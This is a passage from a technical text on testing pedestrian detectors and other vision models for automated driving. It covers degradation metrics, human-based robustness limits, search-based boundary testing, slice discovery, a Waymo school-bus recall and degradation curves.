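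The measures do not always agree. By SSIM, the ARNIQA blur is stronger at level 3. At level 5 the two blurs have almost the same PSNR, about 21 dB, and similar LPIPS scores, yet the loss in SSIM is 0.032 for one and 0.393 for the other. Because this twelvefold gap appears only in SSIM, it suggests that the software may have calculated SSIM differently for the two sets.

Other entries also look like software faults. Five of the 24 image-quality operators produced no measurable change at any level, so a detector would pass those tests on effectively unaltered images. JPEG compression at level 5 in the same set has a PSNR of 0.5 dB, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 241 out of 255, far more than ordinary compression causes. Testers should measure their altered images before running a detector on them, if only to catch such mistakes.

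Becker and colleagues ran the detector YOLOv10-m on all the images and repeated the tests with three other detectors. At the same nominal level, the ImageNet-C operators generally reduced average precision more than the image-quality operators did. This fits the purpose of each set, since ImageNet-C was designed to disrupt recognition, while image-quality researchers choose levels that viewers can tell apart. Some camera and system faults caused abrupt failures that neither the ImageNet-C nor the image-quality operators reproduced well.

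Becker and colleagues present LPIPS and the other measures only as descriptions of the images. These comparisons do not show that any of the measures predicts how many objects a detector will miss. Matching two blurs by LPIPS makes the comparison fairer, but the detector may still miss more objects under one blur than under the other.

### What people can still recognise

The makers must also decide how much degradation the system should tolerate, which neither visibility in metres nor an LPIPS score determines. One option is to require it to cope with whatever people can. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) proposed this in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* and tried it on one street image. When they added noise that people would not notice, according to a visibility measure, the detector YOLO v4 labelled an ordinary sign as a traffic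 light.

The 2022 study by Hu and colleagues, which selected its image changes with the CV-HAZOP checklist, turned the proposal into measured limits. Its scale uses visual information fidelity (VIF), an estimate of how much of the visual information in the original survives in the altered image. The visual change is

Δᵥ = 0 if the change is invisible or improves the image, and Δᵥ = 1 − VIF otherwise.

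This avoids a weakness of raw settings, which is that the same setting can have opposite effects on different pictures. For example, the same increase in brightness can reveal a car in a dark picture but wash one out in a bright picture.

About 2,000 participants saw each image for 0.2 seconds and decided whether it contained a car. For each of eight transformations, five people judged each of 1,000 altered images and five judged each original. The researchers then sorted the answers by visual change and found the point where people's performance dropped by a statistically significant amount. Four of the eight pairs of limits were:

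| Transformation | Accuracy holds up to | Answers stay the same up to |
|---|---|---|
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Each limit becomes a requirement. For frost, a model must be at least as accurate on images with a visual change of up to 0.84 as it is on the originals. It must also keep its answers as consistently on images with a change of up to 0.91 as it does on images that barely change. The second requirement can be tested without correct labels because it only compares the model's answers with each other. The two limits for contrast are far apart, presumably because people changed about as many right answers to wrong ones as wrong answers to right ones.

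None of the 13 classifiers tested met either requirement with 95% confidence for any transformation. Many of the shortfalls were small. ResNet50, a widely used classifier, was 99.1% accurate with frost, compared with a required 99.6%. Others were larger. The model RLAT scored 99.1% for JPEG compression on CIFAR-10-C, a small-image version of ImageNet-C, and ranked first of seven. Over the range that people tolerate, it scored 94.4% and ranked fifth.

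A tenth of the images in CIFAR-10 show cars, so a model that always answers "not a car" would be right 90% of the time on a representative sample. RLAT may therefore miss many cars despite its 91.3% accuracy on images with altered contrast. Recall would show this more clearly.

### How far the human limit can guide a requirement

People also fail to see pedestrians in fog, so a system that only has to match human performance may be unsafe in the same conditions as human drivers. The example car must find 90% of pedestrians at 100 m visibility because it drives at 50 km/h in those conditions. If people can find only 80% of them in the camera images, the makers have to improve the sensors, lower the speed or narrow the ODD, and cannot lower the requirement to 80%.

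The experiment tested one class of object under eight transformations, none of which was fog. It therefore gives no limit for fog or for pedestrians, who are smaller than cars in most street images. Even for the same object and transformation, the limit depends on the images. People tolerated frost up to 0.84 in ordinary photographs but only 0.61 in the tiny pictures of CIFAR-10. Makers would have to collect new judgements for their own cameras.

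The method may also set the limit in the wrong place. A driver can look at a pedestrian for longer than 0.2 seconds, so she could recognise more than the participants did. An experiment with few answers cannot detect a small drop in performance, so it will tend to set a looser limit.

Radar works in fog and thermal cameras work in darkness, so it makes little sense to excuse a car that has these sensors for missing a pedestrian just because people can't see the pedestrian either. Human recognition is therefore best treated as a minimum standard. The system should recognise any pedestrian that people can recognise.

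A larger experiment supports this reading. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used 14 corruptions, 16 object classes and 7,718 participants. None of the 21 models matched human accuracy over the full range of visual change, and the gap was widest for blur. But with Gaussian noise, the three best models were more accurate than people once the visual change exceeded 0.85. A severity limit based on human performance would have excluded that range from the test.

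Shen and colleagues also checked how much of the range ImageNet-C covers. They divided the scale from 0 to 1 into 40 equal parts and counted a part as covered if it contained at least 20 images. For the nine corruptions they compared, coverage ranged from 33% for motion blur to 59% for brightness. Almost no images with Gaussian noise fell below 0.5. Two models with nearly identical scores on the benchmark's noisy images performed differently over the whole range.

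Their results also suggest that testers could reuse human results within a family of similar conditions, since people responded similarly to four kinds of noise, and similarly to five kinds of blur. Testers still have to run the detector on each kind separately, because the models reacted differently to strong Gaussian noise and strong uniform noise. *Decompovision* (2023) extends the human-based method to more complex tasks such as object detection by splitting each task into parts and setting a requirement for each part.

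### Five sources of test images

Once the makers of a test have chosen the severity levels, they can produce matching images by recording real traffic, staging scenes, altering photographs, simulating streets in three dimensions or using a generative model.

| Source | Cost | Control over conditions | Labels | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | High for rare conditions | Very little | People must add them, which is hard in fog or glare | Highest |
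| Staged | High per test | Good for positions, limited for weather | Reliable if the testers measure positions | Real light and optics, but few people and places |
| Altered | Low | Exact for the added effect | Carry over if nothing moves or disappears | Real scene with an approximate effect |
| Simulated | High to build, low per image | Almost complete | Exact | Depends on the models of light, materials and camera |
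| Generated | Low | Loose | Someone has to check them | Often convincing to look at, with no guarantee of correct physics |

Recorded images show conditions as the car will meet them, but testers have to measure the severity while recording. They can't use PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS afterwards, because these metrics compare a degraded image with a clear one, and there is no clear image of the same moment. For fog, testers can measure visibility with a meter beside the road. For glare, they can record the sun's position and the share of saturated pixels.

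Staged tests are the most direct way to check a dangerous situation safely, since the pedestrian can be a dummy.

Altering a photograph lets testers compare a system's performance when one effect changes and the pedestrian, street and camera stay the same, which is rarely possible on the road. However, the added effect may be unrealistic. Simple fog operators reduce contrast equally across the image, although real fog obscures distant objects more than near ones. Adding fog to a sunny photograph also leaves sharp shadows that real fog would have softened, and adding rain leaves the road dry.

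A simulator can make the road wet, soften the shadows and place a child anywhere in the scene. Its labels are exact because the software placed every object. But a detector may fail because simulated skin or cloth looks slightly artificial, and testers could mistake this for a failure caused by fog.

Generative models can add weather that looks consistent across the whole image, but they may also make unrequested changes that leave the labels wrong. The test then counts a false detection when a detector finds a pedestrian the model added without a label, or a miss when the detector correctly reports nothing where the model removed a labelled pedestrian.

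A sensible plan combines simulated and real fog. The makers can film many pedestrians in clear weather, measure their distances, and add simulated fog to the footage at several visibilities to find where performance starts to fall. They can then test near that visibility with staged and recorded fog, because real images are most informative there.

### Checking that the right answer is still right

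Altering an image can also change the correct answer. If elastic distortion shifts a 20-pixel-wide pedestrian 10 pixels sideways, the IoU between her old and new boxes is 10/30 ≈ 0.33. A detector that locates her perfectly would fail the test because the label still marks her old position. The labels in COCO-Degradation do not move with the image, and Becker and colleagues warn that some of the performance loss under elastic distortion is therefore due to labelling error.

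Hasan and Peng updated their labels because seven of their 23 corruptions could move or hide people, for example by cropping the picture or placing an object in front of the crowd. They removed the heads that were no longer visible (a median of 9.4%) and divided the average counting error by the share that remained. An error of 45 people with 10% of the heads removed becomes 45 / 0.9 = 50, which is comparable with the error for the full crowd.

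For the example car, a check could have four steps:

1. Apply the alteration at zero strength. The image and the detector's output should be the same as before.
2. If the alteration moves anything, move the bounding boxes in the same way. If it covers part of a pedestrian, record how much of her remains visible.
3. Measure the contrast that is left between the pedestrian and her background. With the coat and wall from the fog example, the difference falls below one brightness step at a visibility of about 20 m, so rounding to whole numbers can erase her.
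4. Show a sample of the altered images to people who have not seen the originals, mixed with images that contain no pedestrian. If most of them find her, and they rarely report one in the empty images, the original answer stands.

Viewers in the fourth step need time to look at each image, because the step tests whether the information is still there, not whether a driver would notice it at a glance. The empty images are included to identify viewers who guess.

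The makers of the test images should keep an image even if nobody can find the pedestrian in it, because on a real road she would still be there. The correct output for a camera in this condition is "no valid result", so the image tests whether the car detects that its camera is no longer usable. Deleting such images would make the detector look better in thick fog and remove the cases in which slowing down matters most.

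### Whether artificial weather predicts real weather

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared artificial corruptions with real ones in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They tested segmentation models trained on the fair-weather street scenes of Cityscapes. Each model was tested on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at level 3, then on ACDC, a collection of real street images in fog, rain, snow and darkness. For each pair of one artificial corruption and one real condition, they calculated the correlation between the models' scores, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 means none.

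| Artificial condition | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, and that researchers don't need to collect images of real conditions. Their results for fog contradict such a broad claim. A correlation of 0.349 means that performance in artificial fog accounts for about 12% of the variation between models in real fog (0.349² ≈ 0.12), compared with 75% for snow. The weak result for night is less surprising, because ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes images lighter.

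Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. Yet the frost looks nothing like fog, since the software overlays a picture of ice crystals. One explanation is that some models perform better than others under almost any disturbance, which would produce a correlation even if the artificial effect were unrealistic. The high average may partly reflect this difference.

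Scores in artificial and real weather can also correlate perfectly without being equal. Suppose three models score 70, 60 and 50 in artificial snow, but 40, 30 and 20 in real snow. The correlation is 1, yet every artificial-snow score is 30 points too high. The study therefore supports using artificial weather to choose between models, at least for snow, but not to show that a chosen model meets a fixed requirement. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same comparison in almost the same words, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

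To make their artificial weather more realistic, Hasan and Peng adjusted the contrast and colour saturation of their rain, and the brightness and saturation of their snow, to stay within the ranges found in photographs of real weather. This rules out some implausible pictures, but two images can have the same average contrast while the rain hides a face in only one of them.

Hasan and Peng found that, averaged over 26 models, four datasets and three severity levels, the counting error rose by 99% when distant parts of the scene were out of focus, by 84% in haze and by 12% when a shadow fell across the crowd. They state that the same level need not be equally strong for different corruptions, so defocus may rank above haze partly because they chose a stronger defocus.

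The makers of the example car can test their own artificial fog. Suppose they film 300 pedestrians at 30 m in real fog with visibility between 100 and 200 m, each on a separate occasion. They then add fog with the same range of visibilities to clear images of 300 comparable pedestrians. If the detector finds 93% in the artificial fog and 88% in the real fog, the standard error of the difference is

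√(0.93 × 0.07 / 300 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 300) ≈ 0.024.

The artificial fog is therefore probably too easy, by between 0.3 and 9.7 percentage points of recall. With a required recall of 0.90, that difference could decide whether the car passes. The makers can still use the artificial images to compare versions of the detector and find the visibility at which its recall starts to fall, but they need real fog for the acceptance test. They should also compare which pedestrians the detector misses in each kind of fog. If it misses pedestrians in dark coats in real fog and those in light coats in artificial fog, similar recall figures would be a coincidence.

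## Searching for failures the list missed and grouping what is found

Tests of fog, glare and blur cover only the conditions that somebody has listed. An automated search can find others, because each result influences the choice of the next test. The search is a loop:

1. Propose an input, such as a street scene with a pedestrian in it.
2. Run the system on that input.
3. Score how close the system came to failing.
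4. Propose new inputs by changing the ones with the most promising scores.

Suppose a detector finds a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.91, and the detection threshold is 0.5. Repainting a parked car lowers the confidence to 0.90, while moving the pedestrian in front of a dark hedge lowers it to 0.74. The detector passes both tests, but the search continues from the hedge scene because its confidence is lower. Changing the time to dusk lowers the confidence to 0.58, and adding an open umbrella lowers it to 0.46, so the detector misses her. Random testing would have had to combine the hedge, dusk and umbrella by chance.

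The makers still decide what the search can change. If their simulator has no umbrellas, the search will never find this failure.

### DeepJanus: pairs on either side of a failure

In *Model-Based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, Riccio and Tonella (2020) used such a loop to find the inputs at which a system starts to fail. Their tool, DeepJanus, returns pairs of similar inputs, only one of which the system handles correctly.

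For a classifier of handwritten digits, the search might begin with a picture of a 5. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepJanus converts the strokes into a series of control points, shifts some of them slightly and redraws the digit. Each picture has a margin, which is the confidence in "5" minus the highest confidence in any other digit. A picture that scores 0.50 for "5" and 0.45 for "6" has a margin of +0.05. A near-copy that scores 0.46 and 0.49 has a margin of −0.03, so the classifier misreads it as a 6. The search selects for pairs like this one, which look almost identical but have margins of opposite sign. It also selects for pairs that differ from those already stored, so that it doesn't keep returning the same 5.

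Riccio and Tonella also tested a lane-keeping system in a simulated car, using pairs of roads with slightly different bends. The car stayed in its lane on only one road in each pair. When the system was well trained, almost all the roads at this boundary were unrealistic and broke the rules of good civil engineering, but many were valid when it was poorly trained. The position of the boundary is therefore more informative than the number of failures, since a long enough search can find failures in either system.

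A pair can help explain a failure because its members differ so little. But that difference may be only the last of several contributing factors. If the detector finds a pedestrian when her coat has a brightness of 42 and misses her when it is 40, the dusk and the hedge may matter as much as the coat.

DeepJanus needs a compact, editable description of each input. Weißl and colleagues could not use it on photographs of animals and vehicles because these have no equivalent of a digit's control points. For the example car, a simulator could provide the description, with values for the sun's height, the coat and the pedestrian's position.

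### Mimicry: mixing two classes in an image generator

Weißl and colleagues built Mimicry, which uses an image generator called StyleGAN to work with photographs. The generator turns a list of numbers, called the latent code, into a picture. In StyleGAN2, the first three layers of this code mainly control shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the rest control colour.

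To explore the boundary of the class "car", Mimicry takes these steps:

1. It generates a picture of a car, and draws another if the classifier already gets the first one wrong.
2. It looks up the classifier's second choice, say "truck", and generates a truck.
3. It mixes the two codes, w₀ for the car and w₁ for the truck, into a new code, w = κw₀ + (1 − κ)w₁. The weight κ has a separate value for each layer, so the mixture can have the shape of the car and the colours of the truck.
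4. It generates a picture from the new code, runs the classifier and adjusts the weights. If another class becomes the second choice, that class becomes the new target.

The search tries to minimise

|p₁ − p₂| / (p₁ + p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the classifier's confidences in the original class and the target class. If they are 0.48 and 0.44, the score is 0.04 / 0.92 ≈ 0.04. A further objective rewards mixtures whose weights differ from earlier ones. It compares the weights and not the pictures, so two different mixtures may still look alike.

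Two classes tied at 0.05 each would also get a perfect score of 0, even if the classifier were 90% confident in a third class. Weißl and colleagues therefore also counted how often the original class was no longer among the classifier's two most likely answers.

They compared Mimicry with DeepJanus and with Sinvad, which adds random changes to the code of a simpler generator. The five datasets were handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), house numbers (SVHN), small photographs of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10), and ten classes of fish and birds from ImageNet. Each tool could run the classifier up to 15,000 times per test image and had to produce ten images per class. About 20 people per dataset then said which classes they recognised in ten images from each tool. The table gives percentages in the order Mimicry / Sinvad / DeepJanus:

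| Dataset | Original class still in the top two | People recognised any class ("valid") | People recognised one of the two intended classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 / 99 / 98 | 97 / 79 / 83 | 88 / 63 / 78 |
| FashionMNIST | 100 / 95 / 87 | 94 / 76 / 82 | 70 / 48 / 47 |
| SVHN | 99 / 77 / 72 | 87 / 67 / 79 | 57 / 37 / 41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 / 70 / – | 80 / 59 / – | 56 / 38 / – |
| ImageNet | 93 / 41 / – | 71 / 71 / – | 25 / 31 / – |

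Mimicry stayed at the intended boundary much more reliably on the harder datasets. It also came closer to an exact tie on all five, although its lead over Sinvad on MNIST could be due to chance. But for 15,000 classifier runs, it took about 80 seconds on the four simpler datasets and almost seven minutes on ImageNet, while Sinvad took 3 to 8 seconds.

The validity figure for ImageNet depends on a loose definition of validity. An image counted as valid if people recognised any of the ten classes, so a mixture of a hen and an ostrich counted even if they saw a stingray. People recognised one of the two intended classes only 25% of the time. These percentages come from only ten images per tool.

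None of the figures is an error rate. If a picture looks half like a 5 and half like a 6, a classifier that divides its confidence equally has arguably given the best possible answer. People still saw the original digit in 46% of judgements of Mimicry's MNIST images, compared with 69% for DeepJanus. Testers who want evidence of errors have to keep only the images that people label clearly and the classifier gets wrong.

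Weißl and colleagues tested classifiers on images of at most 128 by 128 pixels, but the example car runs a detector on much larger images. For a missed pedestrian, the neighbouring "class" is the background, so a mixture might simply remove her from the image.

### Failures outside the valid domain

"Valid" can mean that people recognise the object, that the scene could exist, or that it lies within the ODD. A pedestrian in fog with 60 m of visibility meets the first two criteria but not the third. If the search produces a three-legged pedestrian floating above the road, we learn little about safety from a missed detection, and the makers should not spend money training the detector to recognise such figures.

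The makers still need to act on a failure outside the valid domain if the input can reach the car. For example, the car has to detect when it can no longer rely on the camera because fog is thicker than the ODD permits or mud has made the image unrecognisable. An attacker could also put up a sign with a pattern that no ordinary sign has. The makers can ignore an image for now only if no plausible scene, camera fault or attack could produce it. They should record why, because a new camera or type of attack could later make the image plausible.

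### Adaptive stress testing: likely failures in a sequence

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Likelihood matters because a collision develops over many frames, and a search that can change anything in any of them will find absurd collisions, such as one in which a pedestrian sprints into the road, stops dead and jumps backwards. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method and used it to search for near mid-air collisions between simulated aircraft.

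At each step t, the search chooses a disturbance xₜ, such as an error in a sensor reading or a change in the pedestrian's speed. Its objective is to

maximise Σ log p(xₜ | sₜ), subject to the sequence ending in a failure,

where sₜ is the state of the simulation and p is the probability of the disturbance in that state. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the best sequence is the most probable one.

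Early attempts rarely end in a failure, so the search also needs a measure of how close each attempt came to one. A common solution is reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The program receives log p at every step and a penalty at the end if no collision occurred. The penalty is larger the further the car stayed from the pedestrian, so a near miss counts as progress.

Suppose the example car's camera takes 20 pictures a second, which gives it six pictures of a pedestrian in its lane as the car closes from 30 m to its stopping distance of 26 m. If the detector misses her in all six, the car can't stop in time. The probability of a miss is 0.1 in the first picture and 0.6 in each picture after a miss, because whatever hid her is probably still there. The probability of six misses is therefore 0.1 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.008, and its natural logarithm is about −4.9. In another sequence,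 the detector works but the pedestrian leaps from the pavement at the last moment. That has a probability of one in a million and a logarithm of −13.8. The search should return the six misses because they are more probable.

The result depends on the probabilities the makers put in. If they had assumed that misses in successive pictures were independent, the six misses would have had a probability of 0.1⁶, also one in a million, and the two failures would have seemed equally likely.

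In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), Koren, Alsaif and colleagues applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. They compared a search that builds a tree of possible sequences with one that trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. The neural network found failures that were more likely to occur, and it needed fewer runs of the simulator.

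Neither search is guaranteed to find the most likely failure. The car's failure rate includes the probability of every sequence that ends in failure, not just the one found. Testers often replace the real detector with random errors in the pedestrian's position to make the simulation faster. Such a test can show which perception errors the rest of the car cannot tolerate, but not which images cause them.

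### Saving test runs with TestifAI

This searching takes many runs, so it helps to do fewer runs on the conditions already in the test plan. Arif and colleagues use a tool called TestifAI to predict accuracy under three or four combined image changes from tests with one or two. Three types of change with six levels each, including "none", give 216 combinations. TestifAI runs the 91 with at most two changes and predicts the other 125. With four types of change, it would run 171 of 1,296.

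It also processes each test in batches of 100 images and stops when accuracy has settled. For the detector on city-driving images, the two measures together cut the number of images processed from about 216,000 to 58,000, or by 73%. Arif and colleagues report a reduction of 60–80% over all five tasks.

The method assumes that testers can split a condition into separate changes, give each a fixed set of levels and combine them without altering the correct answer. The figure of 216 tests also assumes that the order of the changes does not matter. If blurring an image before changing its contrast had a different effect from blurring it afterwards, there would be 916 tests.

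Another assumption is that results from simple tests are enough to predict results from complicated ones. The experiments support this on average, since predictions based on the simplest tests were more accurate than those based on the same number of randomly chosen combinations. However, Arif and colleagues chose their prediction model's settings by checking it against real results from tests with three changes, so a new user would also have to run some of those tests to repeat that step.

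TestifAI cannot reveal a condition that nobody listed, but it can free up test runs for a search that might.

### Why single failures need grouping

After a search or a road test, developers may have thousands of errors. Fixing them one image at a time would be impractical, and an average over all of them can hide a serious pattern.

The best-known warning comes from medical imaging. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues examined a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its overall AUC was 0.87, meaning that it had an 87% chance of giving a randomly chosen X-ray with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. But many of the patients already had a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 on X-rays with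 a drain and 0.77 on those without one.

The model was therefore weakest on untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis. It had apparently learned to use the drain as a sign of the disease. The dataset labelled the disease but not the drain, so the usual evaluation could not show the difference between treated and untreated patients until a radiologist labelled the drains.

A street dataset can contain a similar hidden subgroup, such as pedestrians with umbrellas, because it may label every pedestrian but no umbrellas. Slice discovery looks for such groups by starting from the errors.

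### From errors to a described slice

The makers should first sort the errors by type. A missed pedestrian and a false box on a lamp post may both occur at dusk but have different causes. For still images, *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) provides rules based on the overlap, or IoU, between the detector's box and a real object:

| Error type | IoU with a real object | Label on the box |
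|---|---|---|
| Wrong class | At least 0.5 | Wrong |
| Wrong position | 0.1 to 0.5 | Right |
| Wrong class and position | 0.1 to 0.5 | Wrong |
| Duplicate | At least 0.5 | Right, but a better box already matches the object |
| False object | Below 0.1 | Any |
| Missed object | No box, and none of the errors above accounts for it | None |

TIDE also estimates how much average precision would rise if the makers corrected all errors of one type. This helps them choose which type to fix first, although the estimate does not account for the consequences of each error. Late and flickering detections need separate rules, applied to each person across the video.

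Next, the testers crop each image around the pedestrian's true position, with some of the background, because the detector draws no box around a pedestrian it misses. A separate neural network turns each crop into an embedding, a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, and similar crops get similar lists. Software then finds groups of crops that have similar embeddings and a high share of errors. The data must include successes as well as errors. If 70% of the misses happened at dusk, the testers can't tell whether dusk makes misses more likely until they know what share of the detected pedestrians were also filmed at dusk.

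The group still needs a description, such as "pedestrians under umbrellas in front of dark hedges". Some embedding networks, trained on captioned images, can compare an image with a phrase, so software can suggest the phrase that best fits the group. A person should check the suggestion and ask a colleague to sort unfamiliar images using only the description. If the colleague can't do this consistently, the description is too vague to test.

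### Forty misses in 80 images

Suppose the detector misses 200 of 2,000 pedestrians, a base rate of 10%. The software returns a slice of 80 images, each from a separate clip, with 40 misses. At the base rate, 80 images would contain 8 misses on average, with a standard deviation of

√(80 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 2.7.

Forty misses are about 12 standard deviations above the average. For a group chosen in advance, the probability of at least that many would be less than one in 10¹⁸.

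But that tiny probability does not apply here, because the software chose the group after seeing the errors. If it could group any images it liked, it could combine 40 of the 200 misses with 40 of the 1,800 successes and get a miss rate of 50%, even if the errors were random. Real methods must group images that look alike, but they still try many groups and return the worst.

The testers can measure the effect of this freedom by shuffling the results. They randomly reassign the 200 misses among the 2,000 images, run the whole grouping procedure again and repeat this many times. If the procedure often finds groups with 40 misses in 80 shuffled images, the original group is no evidence of a pattern. If it never does, the group probably reflects a real pattern. This check doesn't show that the umbrellas are responsible, because the same images may share a camera, a street or a rainy afternoon.

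To confirm the description, the testers need new images. Before running the detector, they choose 80 that fit it, from different clips and streets, and decide how many misses will count as confirmation. They might require at least 14, because a detector with a true miss rate of 10% would miss 14 or more of the 80 only 2.7% of the time.

Suppose the new images contain 24 misses. The slice is real, but its miss rate is 30% (95% interval about 21% to 41%) instead of 50%. Some decline is normal, because the software selected the original group partly for misses that happened by chance. If the new images contained only 9 misses, the testers would have no good evidence that the description identifies a weakness.

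If they check ten slices this way and all ten are false, the chance that at least one reaches 14 misses is about 24%. Raising the limit to 17 reduces that chance to about 2%.

The testers can then vary the description. If pedestrians with umbrellas in front of pale walls cause no failures, the hedge matters too. This comparison also needs new images.

### How well slice discovery works

Researchers often test these methods on slices they already know about. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used 1,235 settings in which a model was known to do badly on a particular slice. Its method groups images by embedding, correct label and model output together, then suggests a phrase to describe each group. It identified the slice in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave its exact name in 35%. This was an advance at the time, but the method still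 missed the slice in most settings, so a report of "no slice found" is weak evidence that none exists.

People may also misread a slice that the software has grouped well. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 participants 40 slices from an object detector and asked them to guess where it did badly. The tools gave some advantage over a simple baseline, but participants still had difficulty forming the right hypothesis.

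More recent methods use language earlier in the process. *LADDER* (2025) uses a language model to propose testable explanations for errors, and its evaluation covered more than 200 classifiers on six datasets, including medical images. *HiBug2* (2025) first lists visual attributes relevant to the task, then searches for combinations of them with high error rates. It can also predict high-error combinations that are absent from the validation images. Both report better results than earlier methods.

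The new methods make slices easier to understand, but they depend on what the language model or the attribute list can express. A slice caused by a faint reflection inside the lens may have no obvious name. The makers of the example car should therefore still look at groups of similar errors that lack a convincing description. They should also test fluent explanations on new images, just as they would test vague ones.

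### Cause, repair and retest

Once the testers have confirmed the umbrella slice, they add it to the failure catalogue. Someone must then identify the cause before anyone can choose a repair. If the training set contains only 12 umbrellas, a lack of examples is a plausible cause. If it contains 5,000 but the annotators usually drew the box around the legs, more images with the same labels would not help. The makers can test a suspected cause by changing one thing at a time, for example by removing the umbrella from a simulated scene.

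The makers may respond by adding training images, correcting labels, adding a sensor or narrowing the ODD. If they add the 80 confirmation images to the training set, they can't use them for the retest, because the detector may do well on them only because it was trained on them. They should therefore run both the old and the new version on another set of new images.

Suppose the old version misses 24 of 80 pedestrians in this set and the new one misses 6. The repair has clearly helped. But 6 misses in 80 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14%, so a larger sample is needed to show that the detector meets the 10% limit (see the earlier calculation of test numbers).

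The makers also have to repeat the tests for the other entries, because a version that detects people under umbrellas may start to mistake café parasols for people. Finally, they need to check the car's behaviour, since a better detector does not help if the planner still reacts too late.

### A repair that the regulator had to recheck

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had to fix how its cars behave near school buses. Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. After media reports that a Waymo car had driven around such a bus, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

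Waymo gave its explanation that December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A feature stops its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. Some cars that were stopping or had stopped for a school bus then classified themselves as blocking it and drove on. Waymo linked 12 citations to this behaviour but no collisions. After what it called successful validation, it installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

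The incidents continued. The school district in Austin, Texas, told CBS News that Waymo had received its 20th citation of the school year by 1 December (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, to assess whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified in its first investigation took place after 17 November 2025.

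Waymo says the original defect lay in how the software predicted what the bus would do and decided to move, not in perception. The recall report states that the sensors remained fully functional, but this alone would not rule out a perception error, since a model can mislabel a good image. NHTSA has not made a finding on the later incidents, and one purpose of the recall query is to identify their causes.

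One of these incidents involved a human error. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigation board, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026, in clear weather and daylight. The car asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The car may have asked because its perception system was uncertain, or because it routinely asks for confirmation. The board is still investigating the cause. Either way, a retest that covered only the feature for priority vehicles would not have caught this failure.

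The fix may have reduced violations even if most of them happened after it. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the repair was complete, and the period afterwards is much longer. Suppose the cars made 12 violations in 10,000 encounters with stopped school buses before the fix and 20 in 100,000 afterwards. Most violations would have happened after the fix, although the rate had fallen by five-sixths. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) includes Waymo's statement to Reuters that it had received no citations since March 2026. That is also hard to interpret without the number of encounters, because school buses run less often in the summer holidays. In addition, not every violation leads to a citation.

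To retest this failure mode, Waymo would need to count both encounters with stopped school buses and violations. A car passes the test only if it waits until the bus has turned off its red lights and folded in its stop arm. The same criterion applies whether perception, prediction or a remote assistant would have caused a mistake.

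## Measuring how performance falls as conditions worsen

The makers of the example car can retest a repaired detector at a single visibility, but they can't infer from a pass how it will perform in thicker fog. For that they need a degradation curve, which plots performance against the severity of one condition. Researchers usually condense such curves into a single score, which makes detectors easy to rank, but most of the usual scores can rank an unacceptable detector above an acceptable one.

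### Two detectors in the same fog

Suppose the makers have to choose between detectors A and B. At each of five visibility levels, they film 300 pedestrians, each on a separate occasion and 30 m ahead, and run both detectors on the same images. The results are invented, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Visibility | Required recall | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90 | 0.95 (0.92–0.97) | 0.97 (0.94–0.98) |
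| 200 m | 0.90 | 0.90 (0.86–0.93) | 0.96 (0.93–0.98) |
| 100 m | 0.90 | 0.82 (0.77–0.86) | 0.95 (0.92–0.97) |
| 75 m | 0.70 | 0.70 (0.65–0.75) | 0.72 (0.67–0.77) |
| 50 m | None | 0.53 (0.47–0.59) | 0.30 (0.25–0.35) |

The makers plot recall against visibility, show each interval as a vertical bar, and join the points. They add the required recall as a stepped line. They can then read each curve's level, slope and largest drop, and the visibility at which it crosses the requirement.

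The level is the recall at a stated visibility. Averaged over all five visibilities, it is 0.78 for both detectors.

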